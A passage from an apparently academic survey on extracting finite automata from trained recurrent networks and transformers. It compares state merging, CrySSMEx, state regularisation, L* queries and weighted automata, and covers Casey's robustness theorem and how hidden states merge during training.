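Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid choosing the number of parts in advance. They begin with a small sample of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix, or beginning, of the strings. The string 10, for example, contributes states for the empty string, 1 and 10. Each state records whether the network accepts or rejects its prefix and the hidden vector that the prefix produces. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on these prefixes but doesn't classify any other string.

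The next step merges two states whenever they meet both of these conditions:

- the network gives the same verdict for both;
- the cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number such as 0.01.

Merging two states on the same branch of the tree creates a loop, which lets the automaton read strings of any length. The merged state inherits the transitions of both originals, so it may have two successors for the same symbol. The automaton is then nondeterministic, and a standard construction makes it deterministic before minimisation.

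The matching verdicts ensure that the output equation holds for the sampled prefixes. The merging rule does not compare the successors of the two states, so the transition equation depends on the assumption that hidden vectors pointing in nearly the same direction behave alike.

Merrill and Tsilivis defend this assumption with a limiting case. Their networks use the activation function tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. As all the weights are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the activations approach −1 or 1. In the limit, the network is saturated and has only finitely many hidden states. In a saturated network with 100 units, two vectors that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 therefore merges only identical vectors, which must have identical successors. Merrill and Tsilivis also prove that in networks close enough to saturation,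 two sufficiently similar vectors correspond to the same saturated state. They did not measure how saturated their own networks were, because a small κ worked well without that measurement.

For grammar 2, a threshold of κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation then removed. As with K, minimisation can repair a partition that is too fine but not one that is too coarse.

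For the main experiment, Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, even on longer strings, so accuracy and fidelity coincide here. They then extracted automata using only 300 strings of ten symbols, repeated this with five different samples for each grammar, and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. The method found the correct automaton every time for grammars 1 to 6, and in three runs out of five for grammar 7, where average accuracy was 99.6 per cent. A k-means baseline with K = 20 also succeeded on grammars 1 to 6, but its accuracy on grammar 7 was only 57 per cent, roughly chance.

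### Training past perfect accuracy

The networks in this experiment reached perfect accuracy on the development strings within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about twenty more. For grammar 6, the network was perfect on the development strings after both two and twenty passes, but they could extract the correct automaton using far fewer sample strings after twenty.

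Merrill and Tsilivis also counted the states that remained after merging but before minimisation. For grammars 1 to 6, this number tended to fall as training continued, though with some sharp upward jumps. The hidden vectors for equivalent histories seem to have moved closer together, which they call implicit merging. They speculate that this happens because the weights keep growing and push the network towards saturation.

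If this is right, the assumption that each part corresponds to one state can become more accurate during training while the outputs stay the same. A network's test score would then be a poor guide to whether extraction will work, and researchers should state which point in training a mechanistic account of the network applies to.

### Splitting a part when its members disagree

K-means ignores transitions when it draws its partition, and state merging looks only at verdicts and angles. Jacobsson designed an algorithm, CrySSMEx (short for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), that uses the conflicts themselves to draw the partition. It starts with all the recorded hidden states in a single part and then repeats three operations:

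1. Build a machine with probabilities from the recordings, showing how often each part leads to each output and to each other part.
2. Find the parts whose output is uncertain or, if the output is certain, those whose next part is uncertain. Take the symbol for which the uncertainty is greatest, sort the hidden states by what followed it, and split the part accordingly.
3. Merge parts that no recorded continuation tells apart.

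To split a part, the algorithm averages each group of hidden states and assigns every vector to the nearest average. If this fails to separate the groups, it splits again. The algorithm stops when every probability is 0 or 1.

On the parity network, a single split is enough. Splitting by output puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one group, whose average is (0.5, 0.5), and (1, 0) in the other. Each vector is closer to its own group's average than to the other's, and no conflicts remain. CrySSMEx therefore finds the partition that k-means rejected, because it uses what the network does next from each hidden state, while k-means uses only the positions of the states.

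When CrySSMEx finishes, it has checked the transition equation on every recorded step, unlike the other methods described so far. The result still depends on the recordings covering the cases that matter. If a symbol never followed any hidden state in some part, the machine has no transition for that symbol from that part. The algorithm may also never finish, since a network with chaotic dynamics may produce new conflicts at every round.

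Jacobsson aimed for fidelity, so he wanted the extracted machine to reproduce the network's mistakes. He compared methods that aim for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes how the patient would be if healthy. Among the studies he reviewed, he found none that tested fidelity separately from accuracy.

Jacobsson applied CrySSMEx to 100 networks with two hidden units, trained to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n no greater than ten. Every extraction gave a machine with eleven states that matched its network's outputs on the recorded strings. A regular grid usually needed at least 40 intervals per unit to match the outputs, which gave between 25 and 70 states. The eleven-state machines were of two types, one from 90 of the networks and the other from the remaining ten. Jacobsson thinks the networks probably had different dynamics. The uniqueness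 of the minimal automaton does not rule this out, because it applies to a machine's behaviour on all strings, and the recordings left some transitions undefined.

An automaton can be extracted even from a large network. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied a version of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. They recorded 200 sentences and reduced the output to five classes: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" and end of sentence. After one round of splitting, the machine had one state for each class. It could not predict whether a singular or a plural verb would come after "that", although the network always got this right. One group evidently still contained hidden states for both singular and plural nouns. The next round produced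 seven states, but some transitions were still uncertain. If a machine keeps its probabilities instead of replacing them with a majority vote, the reader can see where the bridge map fails.

### Networks built to have discrete states

All these methods infer the partition after training. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, build it into the network. A state-regularised network has k extra vectors called centroids, s₁ to s_k, which it learns together with its other weights. At each step the usual update rule produces a provisional vector u. The network compares u with every centroid and turns the results into probabilities:

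αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ)

Here u·sᵢ is larger the better u matches the centroid sᵢ, and τ is a number called the temperature. In one version, the next hidden state is a centroid picked at random with these probabilities. In another, it is the average of all the centroids, weighted by the probabilities. As τ approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the best match, so the two versions become the same.

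Wang, Lawrence and Niepert prove that in this limit the network's transitions are those of a deterministic finite automaton, provided that the hidden state is its only memory. Each part of the partition now contains a single vector, so it has only one successor for each input symbol. The bridge laws are also specified independently of behaviour, since "state 3 is the centroid s₃" refers to a vector that can be looked up in the trained network. The transitions follow from the update rule, without the assumption that each part is one state.

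The experiments came close to this limit but did not reach it. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that learn how much of the old hidden state to keep at each step. The networks had 100 hidden units, 50 centroids and a temperature of 1. The next hidden state was the weighted average of the centroids, so it did not have to match any one of them. To extract the automaton, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert followed the most probable centroid at each step, counted the transitions and kept the most frequent ones, much as one does after k-means. So the partition was given in advance, but the transitions still came from a majority vote over recorded strings.

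This procedure recovered the correct minimal automaton for grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and the networks used only as many of the 50 centroids as they needed. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert left out grammars 5 and 6, the two that require counting both symbols, because they tested the method only where an ordinary GRU reached perfect training accuracy within an hour. It is therefore unclear how well the method works on tasks like parity.

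Regularisation also changes what the automaton describes. An ordinary GRU trained on the same strings has no centroids and may arrange its hidden states differently. In 2018, Koul and colleagues took an intermediate approach by inserting quantising layers, which round activations to finitely many values, into networks that control agents. The resulting automaton describes the altered network. Applying it to the original would require showing that the rounding preserved the original transitions as well as the outputs.

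## Does an automaton learned by querying a network describe its mechanism?

Partition methods start from a network's hidden states, but an automaton can also be built from the outputs alone, by choosing strings, running the network on them, and working out which input histories a machine must distinguish to produce those outputs. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm for this, L*, in 1987. On recurrent networks it often gives smaller and more faithful automata than clustering does, but that doesn't establish whether these automata describe anything inside the network.

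### The table behind L*

L* learns an unknown regular language by querying a teacher. The teacher answers membership queries, about whether a given string is in the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a given automaton recognises the language. If the automaton does not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

The answers go into a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes. The entry for prefix s and suffix e is 1 if the string se is in the language and 0 otherwise. The upper rows are candidate states. The lower rows, which extend each upper prefix by each symbol, supply the transitions. The lecture notes *CS 4510* give two conditions that the table must meet:

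- It is closed if every lower row matches some upper row.
- It is consistent if two upper prefixes with the same row still have the same row after one adds the same symbol to both.

If the table isn't closed, L* moves an unmatched row to the upper part. If it isn't consistent, L* adds a suffix that gives the two conflicting prefixes different rows. Once both conditions hold, each distinct upper row becomes a state of a hypothesis automaton. The row of the empty string is the start state, and the column for the empty suffix gives the outputs. Reading the symbol a in the state for prefix s leads to the state whose row matches the row of sa.

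*Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) presents a version in which no two upper prefixes ever have the same row, so there is no need to check consistency separately. The two runs below use this version.

### L* on parity

Let the language be the strings with an odd number of ones, and write ε for the empty string. L* starts with ε as the only upper prefix and the only suffix. The entries for ε and 0 are both 0, but the entry for 1 is 1, which matches no upper row. L* therefore moves 1 to the upper part and adds its extensions, 10 and 11:

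| Part | Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | 10 | 1 |
| Lower | 11 | 0 |

Now the table is closed. The rows for ε and 1 represent the states Even and Odd, and the lower rows show that a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. The hypothesis is correct, so L* stops after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

The learner can learn parity without a counterexample because the two classes of prefixes already differ in their current output. It does need one when the task is to accept strings in which the number of ones is a multiple of three. With only the empty suffix, the prefixes 1 and 11 have the same entry, 0, so the first hypothesis has two states and never accepts again after reading a 1. The teacher might return 111 as a counterexample.

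Worrell's version traces the mistake by replacing a beginning of the counterexample with the prefix that labels the hypothesis's state at that point, and checking whether the answer changes. A binary search over the length of the beginning finds a symbol at which the answer goes from right to wrong. Replacing the first symbol of 111 changes nothing. Replacing the first two symbols with 1 gives 11, for which the answer is different. The hypothesis was therefore wrong to treat 11 like 1, and the remaining suffix, 1, separates them. L* adds 11 as a prefix and 1 as a suffix:

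| Upper prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

The three rows differ, and they give the correct three-state machine.

Worrell proves that the upper rows never outnumber the states of the minimal automaton. If that automaton has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries, because each counterexample adds at least one row. With an alphabet of k symbols and counterexamples of length at most n, L* needs at most (m + mk)m + m log n membership queries.

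### Using a network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder, because no finite number of runs can establish agreement on every string. If the network and the hypothesised automaton nearly agree, random sampling may take a very long time to find a difference.

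Weiss and colleagues approximate an equivalence query by comparing the hypothesis with a second automaton, which they obtain by partitioning the hidden space. At first the whole space is one part. A breadth-first search explores the second automaton and the hypothesis side by side, pairing each part with the hypothesis state that the same string reaches. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

- The network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a string. That string is a counterexample.
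- The search pairs one part with two different hypothesis states. Some suffix separates those states, so the method adds it to the strings that led to the part and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on any of them, that string is a counterexample. If it never does, the partition is too coarse, and the method splits the part.

To split a part, the method fits a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Each split adds one part, except the first, which cuts the space along up to ten dimensions so that the search does not stop too early. The method returns the latest hypothesis from L* when the search finds no conflict or runs out of time.

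In the hand-built parity network, leaving aside the special first split, the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) start in the same part, but the hypothesis puts the first in Even and the second in Odd. The network confirms the hypothesis, so the search splits the part halfway between the two vectors, at o = 0.5. This leaves (1, 1) together with (1, 0), which causes a second conflict and a second split. The search then finishes with three parts and accepts the two-state machine.

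### Automata from networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first trained a two-layer GRU for each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered the correct automaton from every one in under two seconds. For harder tests they also used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another gated design. All the networks classified their training strings perfectly. The table gives results for several tasks, with three networks in each of the first three rows:

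| Task | Network and units per layer | Last automaton | Time | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-state automata | GRU, 50 | 11, 11 and 155 states | 30 s limit | at least 99.8% |
| Random 10-state automata | GRU, 100 | 11, 10 and 11 states | 11 s on average | at least 99.9% |
| Random 10-state automata | GRU, 500 | 10 states each | 30 s limit | at least 99.9% |
| Balanced parentheses | GRU and LSTM, 50 | correct to nesting depth 8 | 400 s limit | 99.98% on training strings |
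| Digits 1 to 5 in order | LSTM, 100 | 118 states | 400 s limit | 100% on training strings, over 99.9% on samples |
| Flat lists in JSON, a data format | GRU, 100 | 441 states | 400 s limit | 100% on training strings and samples |
| Email addresses | LSTM, 100 | 134 states | 400 s limit | near chance on training strings |

Dividing each hidden unit's range in two, as Giles and colleagues had suggested, did not produce a complete automaton for the random languages even in 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. L* has the advantage of starting with a small, complete automaton and adding states only when the network's outputs require them. But it can stop too soon. For one LSTM trained on a five-state language, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

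The larger automata exposed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. The email network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The digit network also had perfect training and test scores. Seven states are enough for its task, which was to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. An extraction that aimed for accuracy would have stopped there, but 85 seconds later the search found that the network accepted "aca11". Further counterexamples increased the automaton to 118 states. The training and test strings could not have revealed the difference, because the correct automaton agrees with the network on all of them.

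Using the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples made a large difference. When random sampling replaced the partition of hidden states, the automata for balanced parentheses agreed with the GRU on 87 per cent of the training strings and with the LSTM on 94 per cent, and they were correct only to nesting depths 2 and 3. For the email network, sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one that Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

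### Weighted automata and language models

To describe a network that outputs probabilities, an automaton must have numerical outputs. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines a weighted automaton with n states as a machine whose state is a vector of n numbers. Each input symbol multiplies the vector by a matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of the vector's components. For the parity of the 1s in a string, the vector can start at (1, 0). The symbol 0 leaves it unchanged and the symbol 1 swaps its components, so the second component gives the parity.

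The L* table also works for weighted automata, with numbers in place of yes and no. A table that covers all prefixes and suffixes is called a Hankel matrix, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is the smallest number of states the automaton can have. Spectral methods fill in a finite part of this matrix from the network's outputs, factor it by singular value decomposition, and compute the automaton's matrices from the factors, without using the network's hidden states. The number of states can depend on which numbers represent the outputs. For parity, the rank is 2 if the outputs are 0 and 1, but only 1 if they are +1 and −1, because each 1 in the input then just changes the sign.

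Okudono, Waga and colleagues made more use of the network's hidden states in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2020). Their method fits a function from these states to the vectors of the current weighted automaton, then uses that function to choose which strings to test in an equivalence query.

Natural language is difficult for all these methods because its vocabulary is so large. One news dataset has 20,317 different words, so L* would need 20,317 lower rows for every state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or even infinite alphabets by learning from recorded runs instead of queries. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, also used recorded runs. They clustered the network's output probabilities,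 treated each cluster as a state, and counted how each word moved the network between clusters. By their estimate, half the words in the news dataset occur at most about twice, so most of the transitions for these words are missing.

Wei and colleagues filled in missing transitions by borrowing them from clusters with similar outputs and giving the automaton some probability of staying in its current state. On two datasets, their automata matched the networks' outputs better than those from earlier methods. But many of the transitions are guesses about what the network would do, so the automaton cannot support a derivation that depends on them.

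Recent work on large language models returns to tables of prefixes and suffixes. The entries are logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. The algorithm in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) keeps adding prefixes and suffixes as long as they raise the table's rank. It is not guaranteed to find the full rank, because some of it may come from sequences too rare to discover. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) assumes that the original model is equivalent to a certain low-rank linear recurrent network, and learns a model with nearly the same output probabilities. The learned model need not have that form, so it may copy the outputs well without sharing the original's structure.

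### Why outputs alone cannot give a reduction

Every state in an L* hypothesis is a row of the table, and every row is a list of outputs. The parity network with three hidden vectors and the version that carries forward only the parity bit produce the same five entries, so L* returns the same two-state machine for both, and the machine does not show which network it came from.

The learned automaton is therefore the behavioural account or an approximation to it. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explicitly bases L* on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The upper part of L*'s table contains one prefix from each class of histories that the current suffixes can distinguish. With enough suffixes, these become the classes that define the behavioural account. A reduction has to derive the automaton from the network's activations and update rule, and L* gives no information about either.

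The size of the automaton can be misleading too. It measures the complexity of the network's behaviour, though Weiss and colleagues regard it as a sign of the network's inherent complexity. The network that compares the number of ones with the number of zeros needs only two ReLU units, yet L* would keep adding states for it, one for each new difference between the counts. The networks for balanced parentheses may be counting as well. Most of their counterexamples led L* to add one more level of nesting, as one would expect from a counter, but also from a network that had memorised each level separately.

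### Which uses of hidden states go further?

Extraction is behavioural if its result is a claim about outputs only, and mechanistic if it also gives a bridge map in terms of activations and checks that map against the update rule. A method can use hidden states heavily and still be behavioural. Weiss and colleagues, for example, use the network's hidden states to find counterexamples. Different hidden states might lead to different counterexamples, and so to a different automaton if extraction runs out of time, but each state of that automaton would still be based on the network's outputs.

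da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, removed the hidden states from a related method. It extracts grammars for languages with nested brackets, and it originally searched a recurrent network's hidden space for counterexamples. They replaced the search with random samples, so the method also works on transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state. At the i-th equivalence query it draws

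n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples. The probability of accepting a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a proportion ε of the sampling distribution is then at most δ. If both are 0.005, the first query takes about 1,200 samples. This guarantee is purely about outputs, and it says little about strings that the distribution rarely produces.

The partition that Weiss and colleagues discard could supply a bridge map. When their search ends without a conflict, it has paired every part it visited with one state of the automaton. On the parity network, this pairing is the correct bridge map, stated in terms of o and a. The function that Okudono and colleagues fit by regression could also supply one. Neither can be accepted as a bridge map without further checks. Weiss and colleagues found that automata built from the partition were often less accurate than the hypotheses from L*. Their search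 also follows only one vector from each part, so one would have to show that all the reachable vectors in a part have equivalent successors.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, did examine activations after adapting the method of Weiss and colleagues to one-layer transformers. They used the extracted machine to generate strings that end in the same state, then checked whether the activations for these strings pointed in the same direction. They did for several simple languages. For parity, L* recovered the exact two-state machine from two of the three transformers, but the activations did not align at all. These transformers had not learned parity perfectly, and the states might have taken some form other than a direction. Even so, recovering the correct automaton was not evidence that its states could be found in the activations.

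Finding the states would not show whether the network uses them. X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and clustered their activations into four groups. In the easiest setting, the transitions between groups were close to those of the process, with an average divergence of 0.114. An untrained transformer did almost as well, at 0.120, so the match was not evidence of learning. X then replaced an activation with the average for a chosen group. The divergence between the network's output and the correct output for the corresponding state fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong group raised it to 0.938. Output queries cannot provide such evidence because they change only the input.

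### What a faithful automaton rules out

A defender of query methods can correctly reply that any mechanism has to produce the network's behaviour, so a faithful automaton limits what the mechanism could be. The limit is strict for claims about the minimum number of hidden states. Prefixes that lead to the same hidden state produce the same behaviour on every continuation, so prefixes with different rows must lead to different hidden states. A table with k distinct upper rows therefore proves that the network can reach at least k hidden states. The proof holds even if the last equivalence query missed a counterexample, because the table's entries come from running the network.

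The digit network must therefore have at least 118 reachable hidden states. If its units could only be on or off, it would need at least seven units. Any account in which the network tracks only the seven states needed for the task is false, and researchers can reject it without examining the weights.

Prefixes with matching rows may still lead to different hidden states, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the parity network. The automaton therefore sets a minimum number of hidden states but no maximum, and it does not determine how they are arranged.

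The limits also depend on which strings one tries. Da Silva and Yovine modified a method that had treated every string with unbalanced brackets as rejected, without running the network on it. They applied the old and new query rules to a transformer trained on balanced brackets, and both gave the correct grammar for that language. But when the new rule ran the transformer on unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. Anyone who relied on the grammar alone would look for a mechanism that rejects unbalanced strings, though this transformer usually accepts them.

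## When do trained hidden states follow an automaton?

We can prove from the rows of an L* table that certain histories lead to different hidden states, but a mechanistic account also requires knowing where those states lie. A network with continuous activations may never return to exactly the same vector, so each state of the automaton has to correspond to a region of hidden vectors. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that such regions must exist under certain conditions, and later experiments have tested whether training produces them.

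### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. The theorem assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that the network gives the correct output on every string even if noise moves the hidden state by up to some fixed distance c at every step.

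In the restatement by *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN means discrete-time recurrent neural network), each state of the automaton has its own region of hidden space, and the regions don't overlap. Each region is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and has a nonempty interior, meaning it contains at least a small ball of vectors.

A proof can start by defining, for each state q of the minimal automaton, the set X(q) of hidden vectors from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton does from q, for every continuation and all permitted noise.

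1. The regions don't overlap. Any two states of a minimal automaton give different outputs after some continuation, so no hidden vector can match both.
2. The update rule respects the regions. If h is in X(q), then f(h, x) is in X(δ(q, x)), because reading z from the new vector is the same as reading xz from the old one.
3. Each region contains a ball. Suppose a string takes the network to h and the automaton to q. Noise could have moved the network to any vector within c of h, and the later outputs would still have to be correct, so all those vectors are in X(q).
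4. The regions are closed if f and g are continuous and each output symbol corresponds to a closed range of values. A limit of vectors with correct outputs then has correct outputs too.

A similar argument shows that robust networks can recognise only regular languages. Each Myhill–Nerode class of histories needs its own ball, and only finitely many balls of a given size fit into a bounded space. A tanh network with d units, where noise can move each activation by up to c, has room for at most (1 + 1/c)ᵈ classes. With two units and c = 0.1, the limit is 121.

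Casey's original proof of this corollary was faulty because it relied on a more general theorem than the one the paper had stated. *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) stated the general theorem and repaired the proof. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) used a broader model of noise and also found that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the power of analog computation to that of finite automata. The two-unit ReLU network that compares the number of ones with the number of zeros is not a counterexample, because it is not robust. Small errors in its counts add up and eventually reverse the comparison.

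### What robustness adds to a bridge map

If a network agrees with an automaton on every string, there is already a bridge map from the network's reachable hidden vectors to the minimal automaton. Casey's theorem extends this map to a ball around each of those vectors. The extended map therefore covers hidden states that the network would not reach without noise, and it predicts what happens if the hidden state is displaced slightly.

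Rounding the hand-built parity network's output to the nearest whole number makes the regions easy to find. Even's region is the band where o − a is between −0.5 and 0.5, and Odd's is the band where it is between 0.5 and 1.5. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) both lie in Even's band. The network tolerates any noise below 0.25 in each unit, because this changes o − a by less than 0.5.

The theorem also gives some support to extracting automata with a grid. According to *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995), it implies that the method of Giles and colleagues will find the automaton of a robust network if the grid is fine enough. Closed regions that don't overlap in a bounded space are some minimum distance apart, so a small enough box cannot touch two of them. But no finite set of test strings can show that a network is robust on all strings.

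Fitting the training data does not guarantee that a network's hidden states follow a finite automaton. Blair and Pollack trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original, small sets of strings. They divided the reachable hidden vectors into accepting and rejecting ones, then kept splitting any part whose vectors moved to different parts on the same symbol. They did this on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If a network follows a finite automaton, the number of parts, which correspond to states, should level off as the grid gets finer. Otherwise it should keep growing.

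The networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 learned all their training strings within 600 passes through the data. The machines extracted from them had 264 to 341 states on the coarse grid and 806 to 881 on the fine one. After 10,000 passes, the networks still showed no sign of following a finite automaton. The network for grammar 4 changed abruptly. After 371 passes it classified every training string correctly, but the fine grid gave a machine with as many as 2,564 states. One pass later the machine was the correct four-state automaton, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004.

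Visible clusters are not necessary for hidden states to follow an automaton either. The hidden vectors of the network for grammar 5 looked like scattered points, yet the fine grid gave a machine with only seven states. Blair and Pollack stress that such computations are strong evidence about a network but not a proof.

### Decoding the states of the minimal automaton

Michalenko and colleagues looked for the minimal automaton's states on a much larger scale. They randomly generated about 500 regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a network on 1,000 strings, half accepted and half rejected. They then trained a decoder, a classifier that takes the network's hidden vector after a string and predicts the minimal automaton's state after the same string. A perfect decoder would be a bridge map, at least for the strings tested.

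The decoders were generally not very accurate, and their accuracy was lower for larger automata. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the low accuracy was probably due to the hidden states rather than the choice of decoder.

Michalenko and colleagues improved the decoder's accuracy by merging some of the automaton's states, at each step choosing the two whose merger raised accuracy most. Any merger makes decoding easier (with only one state left, every answer is right), so they compared their chosen mergers with random ones. The chosen mergers raised accuracy more, and relatively few were needed to reach 90 per cent. The coarser automaton may be nondeterministic, and it accepts all the strings in the original language and usually others.

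They also checked whether the network's transitions match the automaton's. They decoded the network's next hidden vector, and separately decoded the current vector and applied the automaton's transition. If the two results fall in the same merged state, the equation B(f(h, x)) = δ(B(h), x) holds up to the mergers. It too held for most recorded steps once a few states had merged.

A network that gives two states of a minimal automaton the same hidden vectors must misclassify some strings. In one of the languages, a string may begin with three or more digits from 4 to 6, and must then have a 3 followed by one or more digits from 4 to 6. The network merged two states that both read runs of these digits, apparently one before the 3 and one after it. The correct automaton has to keep these states separate because it must reject 456 and accept 34.

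Nothing in the training data required the network to distinguish the prefixes 456 and 34. Michalenko and colleagues made the rejected strings by rearranging the symbols of accepted ones, so every training string for this language contains exactly one 3. A 3 must come later in a string that begins with 456 but cannot in one that begins with 34, so the two prefixes never share a continuation in training. The network may have learned an automaton that is correct for its training strings but too coarse for the language.

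### Noise during training

If robustness makes hidden states follow an automaton, adding noise during training should help. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tried this with networks of 20 tanh units. At each step they added a random number, multiplied by the unit's previous activation, to the input of every unit. The tanh function is steep near zero, where noise in the input changes the output, and almost flat near −1 and 1, where noise has little effect. Training therefore drives the units that carry information towards −1 or 1. A penalty on the weights drives the activation of unneeded units to zero, and the noise doesn't affect them because it is multiplied by that activation.

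Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks on nine regular languages, including parity and the Tomita grammars, and on addition in bases 2 and 4. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on the training and validation data. In the network for grammar 3, only four units remained active, and the hidden vectors formed eight compact clusters. Each symbol took all the vectors in a cluster to the same next cluster. The clusters and these transitions gave an automaton with eight states, which minimisation reduced to the correct five.

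They then tested whether the clusters were stable. For two of the languages, they trained 20 networks on strings of up to 100 symbols and ran them on strings of a million. The networks made no mistakes. An ordinary LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on grammar 3, and much sooner on a task that required it to remember the first symbol. In another test, they placed the hidden state in a cluster, moved it at random, and let the network continue reading. The hidden state returned to the expected sequence of clusters within a few steps.

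The second test is an intervention, so it provides evidence about vectors the network would not normally reach. It comes close to showing robustness in Casey's sense, but only for the displacements and strings Oliva and Lago-Fernández sampled.

The network for base-4 addition had 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the hidden layer. This unit presumably stored the carry, which is all the network needs to remember from one pair of digits to the next. An output digit and a carry have only eight possible combinations, so some of the 14 clusters must be equivalent.

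### From memorised strings to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe found that a finite automaton can develop without noise or a penalty on the weights. They trained their 100-unit parity network on all strings of up to ten symbols, starting from small random weights, and tested it on strings of up to 10,000. After each pass through the data they extracted an automaton, counting two hidden vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1 per cent of the vectors' standard deviation.

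At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the small weights kept the hidden vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. Such a tree amounts to memorising the answers and does not determine what the network will do with an eleventh symbol. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the error fell suddenly on strings of all lengths. Merrill and Tsilivis had also seen states merge after accuracy was perfect, but van Rossem and Saxe offer a mathematical account of why.

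### The merger condition

In the model, two strings share N continuations in the training data and have hidden vectors that are close together. The two vectors can move freely, and each continuation has its own smooth map from the hidden vector to the eventual output. The model omits the fact that in a real network the vectors and maps all depend on the same weights. Over short distances the maps are nearly linear, so we can work out how gradient descent on the squared error changes the vectors and maps.

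Let D be the squared distance between the two hidden vectors. Let S be the average squared difference between the outputs for the two strings, divided by D, so that S measures how sensitive the outputs are to the distance. The equations of van Rossem and Saxe imply that

S − S₀ = k(D − D₀), where k = τₕ/(Nτᵧ)

Here S₀ and D₀ are the starting values, and τₕ and τᵧ are the learning times of the hidden vectors and the output maps. S and D therefore rise and fall together.

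Suppose that the correct outputs for the two strings agree on every continuation. Gradient descent then continues until the network's outputs agree as well, which happens when either S or D reaches zero. If S gets there first, the outputs no longer depend on the difference between the vectors, but the vectors remain apart. If D gets there first, the vectors have merged. With k = 1, a pair that starts at D = 1 and S = 3 merges, while a pair that starts at D = 3 and S = 1 stops at D = 2. In general, a pair merges if

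D₀ < N(τᵧ/τₕ)S₀

A larger N favours merging because all the continuations act on the two hidden vectors, while each output map learns from only one continuation. If the correct outputs differ for at least one continuation, the final distance is greater than zero.

The starting values depend on the lengths of the strings. Small initial weights make the update rule shrink distances, by an average factor G at each step, where G is less than 1. D₀ is then roughly proportional to Gᵐ, where m is the length of the shorter string, and S₀ to Gⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest continuation. The condition becomes

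C < N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The right-hand side grows with m, so longer strings should merge more easily. Merging should also require enough training data and small enough initial weights.

### How well the model fits

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and the two strings in every pair agreed on all future outputs. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. Strings of different parity immediately require different outputs, so any network that makes no errors on the training strings has to keep their hidden vectors apart.

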